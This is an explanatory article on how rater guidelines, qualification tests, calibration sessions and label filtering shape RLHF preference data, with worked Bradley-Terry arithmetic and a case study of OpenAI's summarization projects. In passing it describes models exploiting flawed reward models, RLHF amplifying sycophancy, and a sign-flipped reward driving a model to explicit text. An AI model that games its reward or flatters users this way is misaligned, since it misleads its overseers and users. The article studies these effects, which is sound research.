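# How rater training and calibration shape what preference data teaches AI models

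## What do raters do, and how do their judgments reach the model?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' responses. These people are called raters, though many sources call them annotators, labelers, contractors or AI trainers. A rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then marks the best one. Developers use these marks, called preference data, to train a language model to give responses that raters would probably prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

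Raters seldom rely on taste alone, because developers select them, give them written guidelines, test applicants on comparisons the developers have already answered, and keep correcting raters after they start work. The training process receives only the choices raters record, so anything that changes those choices can also change the model.

Raters are asked for comparisons because it can be hard to write a rule that scores behaviour correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a rule, called a reward function, and a designer has to write it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard this is when success is difficult to define formally, and how a badly specified rule can lead to behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Comparisons help because most people can pick the more tactful of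 two answers, even though nobody knows how to write a formula for tact.

### One comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One response was just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from OpenAI's GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's response.

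A participant could prefer this response for at least three reasons: it gives the right name, uses full sentences, and includes a warning. The recorded choice is the same whichever reason led to it. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to be accurate, to write longer responses, or to add caveats, and would probably learn some mixture of these.

The choice is also relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In many interfaces, raters also indicate how much better the winner is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that requires raters to favor one response. Developers usually reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a strong preference and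 a near-tie can end up as identical records.

Some developers ask raters to rank several responses, which yields more pairs per prompt. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

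The developer's priorities also shape how ratings are converted into pairs. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, gives its conversion rules in full. A ranking of four responses becomes up to six pairs. If a rater found all four unsatisfactory and wrote a better one, that response ranks first and the maximum rises to ten. A smaller part of the data came from raters who scored single responses from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and verbosity. For these, the response with the higher average score is treated as the preferred one, so a point for suitable length counts as much as a point for correctness.

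### From many comparisons to a trained model

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Ouyang and colleagues started from a language model, removed the final layer (the part that produces predictions of the next word), and trained the result to output one number for a prompt and a response. No rater ever supplied such a number. The developers have to infer it from the choices, and for this they need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

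P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on A's reward minus B's. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A is one point ahead, 88% at two points and 95% at three. This difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A.

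Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, in which case fitting pushes the two scores towards the rater's order. Only the differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave each probability unchanged, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another reward.

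Under the formula, disagreement among raters also makes the reward gap between two responses smaller. If seventy of a hundred raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 points in A's favor. If all hundred choose A, no finite gap fits best, so the gap keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. When only one rater sees each pair, the fit averages judgments across similar pairs instead. Greater agreement among raters therefore produces larger reward gaps, which have a stronger effect on the language model in the later stage.

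Liu and colleagues point out that the basic formula treats all raters as if they shared one underlying preference, although raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One fix gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the reward difference, so that a careful rater's choices follow the rewards closely and a careless rater's choices are closer to random. But this still assumes a single correct ordering from which some raters stray more than others, so it doesn't adequately represent a careful rater who wants something different.

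Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. No rater takes part in this stage, so the reward model extends the raters' judgments to responses that no rater has read. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, then about 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning.

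That extension can go wrong, because a reward model is an imperfect guess and a language model under enough pressure will drift towards responses that score well only by exploiting its flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The probabilities are those of the response being scored. The more likely the new model is to produce a response, compared with the starting model, the higher the reward that response needs. The number β sets how much higher.

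Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the best possible language model under the penalized objective, then rearranged the equation to solve for the reward. The reward of a response equals the penalty expression above, β times the log of the probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can then put the probability ratios straight into the formula and train the language model on the pairs. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. The raters' choices enter in the same form as they do when training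 a reward model, so DPO does not remove their influence.

### Four procedures, in the order a rater meets them

**Guidelines**, the written instructions on what counts as a better response, come first. When a developer buys preference data from an outside vendor, the two agree on these documents in detail, including corner cases and priorities. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, calls them "the spec that actually shapes the labels". The Polish project's ranking guidelines, for example, put correctness and helpfulness first. Raters were to use fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and verbosity to separate responses that were otherwise about equally good, and to record a tie only in exceptional cases.

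Candidates next take a **qualification test**, which they must pass before the developer uses their ratings. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes this from a qualification filter, which screens people by native language, location or past acceptance rates without looking at how they handle the task. A test usually contains gold items, which are comparisons or other tasks whose answers the developer has fixed in advance. In *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages, the researchers labelled the test items themselves and set the pass mark at 80%. Expert raters who scored below that went through retraining. The gold answer to a factual item may simply be true, but the gold answer to an item about tone is the developer's judgment, so candidates pass that item by agreeing with the developer.

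The next step is **practice with feedback**. In *PLLuM*, every rater worked through 100 gold items, received an individual report on their errors and joined a group debriefing. Only those whose labels came close enough to the experts' went on to live work. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, adds worked examples before the practice round. For each category of risk, raters study a clearly safe case, a clearly unsafe case and a borderline case, each with the correct label and the reasoning behind it. After practice, they discuss their disagreements as a group. The feedback in both projects also teaches raters, since someone who hears why an answer was wrong can apply the reason to later items.

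**Continued checks** run throughout the work. One kind uses gold items again, this time mixed in with ordinary ones. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises making them indistinguishable from regular work, so that raters cannot be careful only on the gold items. *MultiProSE* (2025), a project that labelled Arabic texts for propaganda and emotion, mixed 100 gold texts into each round and discarded work that scored below 70%. A check like this affects the data directly, because it keeps the judgments of raters who depart too far from the gold answers out of the training set.

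The other kind of continued check is the calibration session, in which raters judge the same items separately and then discuss their differences. *Thomson* (2026) gives advice on running these sessions in studies that produce reference labels for AI judges (language models that score responses in place of people). The shared batch should be full of edge cases, because easy items don't show where the guidelines are unclear. A neutral expert, named in advance, settles any deadlock between two raters. Disputed items go back for reconciliation, and the reconciled answers become gold labels. Disagreements can also expose gaps in the guidelines, which the developer then rewrites, so the standard for raters may change during a project. In the commercial contracts that Lambert describes, a typical delivery runs for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard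 more of the early batches than the later ones.

### Measuring agreement

Pass marks and progress reports need a measure of how often people judge alike. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. Two coins flipped together will match about half the time, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, put it, and nobody would credit the coins with a shared opinion. Cohen's kappa subtracts this free part:

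kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of choosing A but made those choices at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce.

Take two raters who judge 100 pairs and agree on 80 of them. Their kappa depends on how often each picks response A.

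| | Each picks A half the time | Each picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 pairs | 80 pairs |
| Both pick B | 40 pairs | 0 pairs |
| They differ | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The second row explains the right-hand column. Each rater picked B ten times, but they never picked it together. They agreed only because both usually chose A.

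*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a case of such lopsided labels, in which three experts who checked machine-made annotations agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067, because they rated nearly everything "correct". A low kappa in such a case doesn't prove that the raters were careless, since there may have been too few items of the rarer kind to tell. Kowalska and colleagues therefore warn against comparing kappas between studies whose categories are unbalanced to different degrees.

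Developers can largely avoid this problem in comparisons between two responses by shuffling which response appears as A, since each rater should then pick A about half the time. In that case, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. The problem remains for labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", which shuffling can't balance. Some developers set their pass marks in kappa. For example, *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required a kappa of at least 0.75 against expert labels on 50 items. For a two-way choice with both options equally common, that would take 87.5% agreement.

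In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) note that agreement with a gold standard is customarily called validity, while agreement with another rater is called reliability. A group of raters can be highly reliable and still share the same mistake. If the gold answers record a developer's taste, high validity means that raters closely match that taste.

### Two meanings of calibration

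Work on preference data uses the word "calibration" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Rater calibration uses practice, feedback and discussion to bring people's judgments into line with each other or with the developer's. Statistical calibration is how well a model's probabilities match what actually happens. A reward model is well calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, raters choose A about 70% of the time. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses the word in a related statistical sense, for a fit that puts AI judges' scores for different queries on a common scale.

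Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. If a developer has trained its raters to favour cautious responses, a reward model fitted to their choices could predict those choices with the right degree of confidence and would still score cautious responses higher.

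## Why can training raters change what a model values, and not only reduce errors?

Some rater training is quality control. Raters learn to read both responses to the end and to check a claim before they reward it, so they make fewer mistakes. But training can also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction on a question where nobody had made a mistake. That shift can reverse which response the reward model scores higher. Ordinary carelessness will not do this if there are enough labels.

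### Random error and a shared shift

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response gives only the number of days. The other gives the same number, warns about food poisoning and suggests throwing the rice away if in doubt. Both are accurate. Among untrained raters, 60% prefer the plain answer, so the best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in that answer's favour.

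If the raters get careless and 20% of their labels flip at random, the plain answer keeps 48 of its 60 votes out of every hundred and gains 8 of the other 40, for a total of 56. The gap shrinks to ln(0.56/0.44), about 0.24, but the plain answer still wins. If a share e of the labels flips, the plain answer's lead over 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. That factor stays positive until half the labels flip, when the labels become completely random.

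Suppose instead that the developer adds a guideline to prefer the response that warns of a risk, and 85% of raters choose the cautious answer. The gap becomes ln(0.15/0.85), about −1.73. The order reverses, and the gap is more than four times as large as before.

| | Untrained raters | 20% of labels flipped at random | Guideline favouring caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing the plain answer | 60% | 56% | 15% |
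| Reward gap (plain minus cautious) | 0.41 | 0.24 | −1.73 |
| Chance that two raters agree | 52% | 51% | 75% |
| Trained model's choice of the plain answer over the cautious one | 69% | 62% | 3% |

The last row assumes a language model that started out giving the two answers equally often, a penalty strength β of 0.5, and training that reaches the best possible result under the penalized objective, a result that real training only approximates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that in this ideal case the odds of one response over another grow by a factor of exp(gap/β).

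A developer who looked only at the usual quality statistics would see the guideline as an improvement. Raters agree more often, and a reward model that favours the cautious answer matches 85% of the new labels, whereas always favouring the same kind of answer would have matched at most 60% of the old ones.

More labels reduce the effect of random error. If raters choose the plain answer 56% of the time, the cautious answer would win a count of 100 labels by luck about one time in ten, and a count of 1,000 less than one time in ten thousand. But when raters follow the guideline, more labels only make the reversal more certain. The reversal can happen even if only some raters are trained. If a share f of the labels comes from trained raters and the rest from untrained ones, the plain answer gets 0.60 − 0.45f of the votes and loses its majority once f passes 22%.

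Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this kind of arithmetic to the hypothesis that raters under psychological strain might come to favour emotionally validating responses. A move from 50% to 53% on one pair changes the gap by only 0.12, but the same move across a whole class of prompts could give one style a steady advantage. They have not measured this effect in real preference data. They also calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. Raters who trained in the same sessions may also judge alike, though nobody has measured the correlation for preference data.

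Experiments support the claim that reward models tolerate random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting a quarter of the training labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, only from 84.3% to 80.4%. Shifting the labels systematically did no more harm, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, so a shift isn't damaging merely because it is systematic. By the arithmetic above, a shift matters most when it moves a pair across the 50% line.

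A simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) shows why a developer might miss the problem. Reidsma and Carletta created artificial items with known true labels, corrupted the labels and trained a neural network on them. When the simulated coders erred at random, the network still learned the true pattern, even at very low kappas. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score was inflated because the test labels had the same fault. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers took as a guarantee of good data. A developer who tests a reward model on fresh comparisons from the same trained raters runs the same risk.

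A reward model also has to score many responses to each prompt, so a simple count of wins can mislead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, if the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, one kind of response earns a higher average reward than another only if the log-odds of raters preferring it are positive on average across pairs of the two kinds. Log-odds grow without limit as raters approach unanimity, so one pair on which raters nearly all agree can outweigh many pairs on which they lean slightly the other way.

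Suppose raters compare ten plain answers with the same cautious one. Nine of the plain answers each win 60% of the votes. The tenth breaks an absolute rule in the guidelines, and 99% of raters reject it. The plain answers' average log-odds of winning is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so they score lower than the cautious answer on average even though nine of the ten beat it. A strict rule about a narrow class of responses can therefore outweigh a mild general preference.

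Shapira and colleagues also tested how reward affects behaviour. They had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses produced more agreement with a user's mistake when the reward favoured agreeing, and less when it favoured correcting the mistake.

### Selection without teaching

A developer can shift the labels without changing anyone's mind by choosing whose labels to keep. In another invented example, half the applicants agree with the developer's gold answers 90% of the time and half agree 60% of the time. Each applicant judges ten gold items and must match at least eight to pass. About 93% of the first group pass, and about 17% of the second. Expected agreement rises from 75% among all applicants to about 85% among those who pass.

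When the gold answers reflect the developer's taste, such a test can even reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose half the applicants choose the cautious answer 70% of the time and the other half choose it only 10% of the time. Overall, applicants then choose the plain answer 60% of the time, as in the rice example. The developer tests them on ten gold items, with the cautious answer marked correct on each, and sets the pass mark at seven. About 65% of the caution-leaning half pass, and almost none of the other half do. The plain answer's share falls from 60% to 30%, and the reward gap moves from 0.41 to −0.85, although every admitted rater judges as before.

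A similar shift appears in real data when raters are filtered for consistency, which has no obvious connection to their opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The half of raters who judged similar prompts more consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who used this filter only to reduce noise might therefore end up with a stricter standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the filter would change a reward model.

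Developers also select among labels after the raters have finished. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia had three to five raters compare most pairs of responses, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, and the raw labels scored 0.489. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average label was near zero, the midpoint of the scale, raised it to 0.878.

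No rater changed a judgment during this cleaning. It removes slips, which makes sense if the aim is a clear training signal, but it also removes raters who disagree carefully and consistently, along with many of the pairs on which people are divided.

### What is the rater's judgment for?

Whether a shift counts as an improvement depends on why the developer wanted raters' judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

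Raters can serve as an **extension** of the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. In this role, a rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to a rater they think is wrong.

Raters can also supply **evidence**, meaning knowledge the designers lack. It may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or public opinion, such as whether a community would find a joke offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence.

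Under the third role, **authority**, raters help decide how the system should behave. Their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this standing. A random or representative group might, provided the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

Each role requires a different procedure. Coyne makes different recommendations for evidence about facts and evidence about opinion, so the table has a separate row for each.

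| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Designers' gold answers, agreement | Usually a single majority label |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | Usually a single majority label |
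| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold answers nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold answers nor agreement | Majority rule as a starting point, subject to fairness |

Agreement is a sensible target when there is one answer for raters to converge on. That answer is the designers' view under extension and the truth on a factual question, although agreement is only indirect evidence of the truth. If eleven raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Joint training could correct the misconception or introduce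 a new one that every rater shares.

When ratings are meant to measure public opinion, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, raters who agree with each other 95% of the time misrepresent public opinion. When raters are meant to have the authority to decide, pressing them to agree with the developer defeats the purpose of asking them, much as an election would be pointless if the government could disqualify voters for their choices.

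In the rice example, whether the guideline corrected an error depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the judgment of a developer who wants warnings, the 60% majority for the plain answer was a mistake and the guideline corrected it. If raters are evidence of what the public prefers, the 60% figure was right and the guideline distorted it. If raters have the authority to decide, the developer has overruled them. Both answers are accurate, so treating raters as evidence about facts can't settle which is better.

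Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible. Worked examples, screening against gold answers and overruling raters all reduce the independence that authority requires. Extension can be combined with evidence if designers want to follow public opinion or an independent standard, but they should then select raters for their ability to report it. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. An Anthropic assistant from 2022 counts mostly as evidence because its researchers largely let crowd raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless".

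Confusion about raters' roles can damage the data. A rater asked whether a response is harmless may judge it by company policy, community standards or a personal view, and the next rater may use a different standard. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement in many projects. Confusion can also mislead the public. If a company says its raters represent the public but screens them for agreement with its staff, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control over that behaviour.

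One objection to the authority role is that raters answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let them operate without interference. That seems right in principle, but the developer would have to accept decisions it dislikes, and Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to this. A group that the developer has screened with its own gold items would not qualify as independent.

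### Prescriptive and descriptive rating

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive rating, in which raters apply one belief stated in the guidelines, from descriptive rating, in which they give their own opinions. Either can be legitimate, but a developer who doesn't choose between them gets data that is neither a proper survey of people's beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief.

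In prescriptive rating, a disagreement between raters means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should find out which. In descriptive rating, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, and kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is. Detailed guidelines can raise agreement a great deal, as Röttger and colleagues found in an experiment on hate speech, but they can't cover every case, so raters always have to use some personal judgment.

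Of Coyne's roles, extension calls for prescriptive rating. Authority usually calls for descriptive rating, as does a survey of public opinion. The match is not exact, because Röttger and colleagues focus on what raters do, while Coyne focuses on why anyone should heed the result. For example, a rater who predicts what most people would find offensive gives evidence about public opinion without giving a personal opinion. And if a representative public body wrote the guidelines, raters who applied them strictly would extend the public's judgment instead of the company's.

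An advantage of prescriptive rating is that the belief raters apply is written down, so people outside the company can read it and argue with it if the developer publishes the guidelines.

### Splitting the rating into dimensions

A single response can raise several of these questions at once, so Coyne recommends splitting the rating into dimensions, each with its own procedure. Raters would mostly extend the designers' judgment on tone. They would supply evidence about a fact when rating a medication dose, and about community standards when rating offensive language. Representatives of the public would decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy.

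An overall preference mixes all of this together. In the rice example, suppose every rater agrees that one answer is more direct and the other more cautious. In a simple model, the reward gap is the weight raters give to directness minus the weight they give to caution. The guideline moves this difference from 0.41 to −1.73. Raters may have added 2.14 points to the weight on caution, subtracted 2.14 from the weight on directness, or done some of each. Their overall choices on this pair would be the same in every case, but their judgments would differ if only one of the two qualities were at stake.

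*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people can agree about such qualities and still disagree about which response is better. On 21 pairs of responses, seven human raters agreed about individual qualities 92.8% of the time but about the better response only 57.6% of the time. The researchers chose those pairs because AI judges disagreed on them, so the figures don't show how common the pattern is. In a much larger test, 19 AI judges agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities even when they preferred different responses. But agreement was only 64.2% on factual accuracy, which suggests that rating each quality separately would leave some important disputes unresolved.

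*Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowd raters either judge helpfulness and safety separately or give one overall preference, then trained models on each kind of rating. Raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. Training on the overall preference made the model notably more helpful but improved its safety much less than training on the separate ratings did. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better results from separate ratings. However, both projects changed the training algorithm along with the labels, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

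*HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that asking raters for separate scores doesn't guarantee separate judgments. Its raters scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before giving an overall preference. That preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, so raters may have treated "helpfulness" as little more than an overall verdict. A reward model trained on the helpfulness scores alone did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five, 93.0 against 92.4. This result is weak evidence against Coyne, because RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better response, not whether it scores the dimensions separately.

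Even if the separation works, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne admits this, but replies that an overall preference already contains a hidden weighting, and that developers can ask which of the three roles should settle the weights. *Safe RLHF* tested fixed weights on harm from 0.01 to 100 and found that extreme values improved safety or helpfulness at the other's expense. Its preferred method instead adjusts the weight during training to keep average predicted harm below a limit. The developer has to choose that limit but could publish it for others to dispute, whereas a weighting that raters pick up in calibration sessions may never be written down.

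## How have developers selected, trained and checked their raters?

Some developers expect raters to learn part of the standard from feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI's raters compared summaries on six qualities, including accuracy, brevity and style. The researchers listed the qualities roughly in order of importance but gave no firm rules for trading one off against another. They told raters this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website."

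They had a reason to invest in practice and feedback. A year earlier, an OpenAI team with some of the same members had trained models on the judgments of raters it had little contact with, and the models learned something the team didn't want. Comparing the two projects is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on rater training, although much else changed between them.

### OpenAI's first attempt, 2019

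In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters saw four responses at a time and picked the best.

Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, found and managed the raters. The researchers gave Scale short written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had answered themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters and used the items on which several of them agreed as gold items. It mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Scale therefore checked freelancers mostly against its trusted raters' answers and only sometimes against the researchers' own.

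The language model also kept changing while the raters worked. Its newer responses no longer resembled the gold items, so an observant freelancer could have told which items were tests. Because the researchers used labels almost as soon as they arrived, the reward model might have learned from a poor rater before Scale noticed the problem.

Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled a sample of items that raters had already judged. According to a table in the appendix, a researcher and a rater picked the same response on 38% of items about Reddit summaries and 44% of sentiment items, where the task was to choose the happiest continuation. The main text gives 46% for summaries and 38% for sentiment, but the table lists those figures as agreement between raters, so the main text is probably wrong. If the table is right, raters agreed with each other on summaries more often than with the researchers.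 They may have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', but the sample was too small to be sure.

The trained models' summaries consisted of whole sentences copied from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, by similar margins.

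Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions penalized made-up information but didn't mention copying, and the untrained model was accurate when it happened to copy, so training reinforced copying. The researchers found that 55 of 60 summaries from the copying models were accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from models trained only to imitate human summaries.

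That doesn't explain why raters would prefer copied text to a summary written by a person. The researchers' other explanation is that raters could work faster if they mainly looked for copying, because it is quick to check whether a sentence appears in the source. The quality checks didn't catch this. The researchers concluded that raters had been judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn.

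An accident in the same project showed how thoroughly a reward model can learn a single instruction to raters. In the sentiment task, raters had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. When a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, the language model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

### The second attempt, 2020

For the next project, the researchers first judged many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed disagreements with them, and then drafted guidelines for a larger group. New raters did paid training on a shared set of items. For some items, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

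The researchers kept correcting raters during live work. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the raters. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and they sometimes had video calls with researchers about disputed items. The researchers fired the weakest performers. Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, because a confusing summary can seem clear to someone who has already read the post.

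Stiennon and colleagues report that raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about double the 2019 figure for summaries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because raters now chose between two summaries instead of four, which raised the agreement expected from guessing from 25% to 50%. The table shows agreement corrected for this with the kappa formula, using the guessing rate as chance agreement.

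| | 2019, sentiment | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per item | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement from guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Rater and researcher agree | 44% | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers agree | 62% | 61% | 73% |
| Rater and researcher, corrected | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, corrected | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The researchers' agreement with each other roughly indicates how hard the items were. After correction it hardly changed, so easier items probably don't explain why the raters came so much closer to the researchers. The 77% somewhat overstates agreement because it covers only comparisons between summaries from one model and leaves out items on which a rater or researcher had no preference. For the whole training corpus, the estimate is 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still far above 0.17.

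It's harder to say what the new procedure did to the trained model. Between the two projects, the researchers also:

- moved from a model with 774 million parameters to models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion;
- collected labels in large batches instead of continuously;
- changed parts of the training algorithm;
- filtered the Reddit posts and the human-written summaries more strictly;
- recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and another labelling company, Lionbridge, as well as Scale;
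- started reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries.

The new starting point alone could have removed most of the copying. When Ziegler and colleagues tried it in 2019 with Scale's raters, the share of whole sentences copied fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news articles. Comparing the two projects therefore gives decent evidence that the procedure changed the labels, but weak evidence that it changed the model.

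The 2019 raters may also have been less careless than they seemed. In 2020, the better-trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and they had good reasons. From a sample of 143 of these judgments, the researchers looked closely at the 20 in which the preference was strongest. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written them as highlights for people who had already seen the headline.

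On Reddit posts, by contrast, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 raters, though the 2019 raters had preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. This may be the best sign in either project that training and selection changed what raters rewarded. But the stricter filtering had also removed many of the worst human-written summaries, which would have made copying look worse by comparison.

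Stiennon and colleagues also found that raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest items to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Yet leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. This fits the argument in the previous section that reward models tolerate random error. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per item to cover more items.

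Discussion had a larger effect on agreement than anything else the researchers measured. They agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of items, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of the items they had discussed. These figures don't show whether discussion helped them find the better summary or only settle on the same one.

### InstructGPT and its unscreened raters

OpenAI kept this style of supervision in its next projects. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searched the web to answer questions, candidates completed a paid trial lasting a few hours, and researchers checked their work by hand. Every rater also had to complete about 100 comparisons that researchers had answered too, and the raters and researchers agreed 74% of the time. The project used 56 contractors, but the five most active supplied about half the data, so a few people's habits could have strongly influenced the model.

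For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. The prompts covered far more than summaries and sometimes touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted raters who would notice harmful content and think about how different groups would react to it. They screened candidates on four things:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared these marks with their own.
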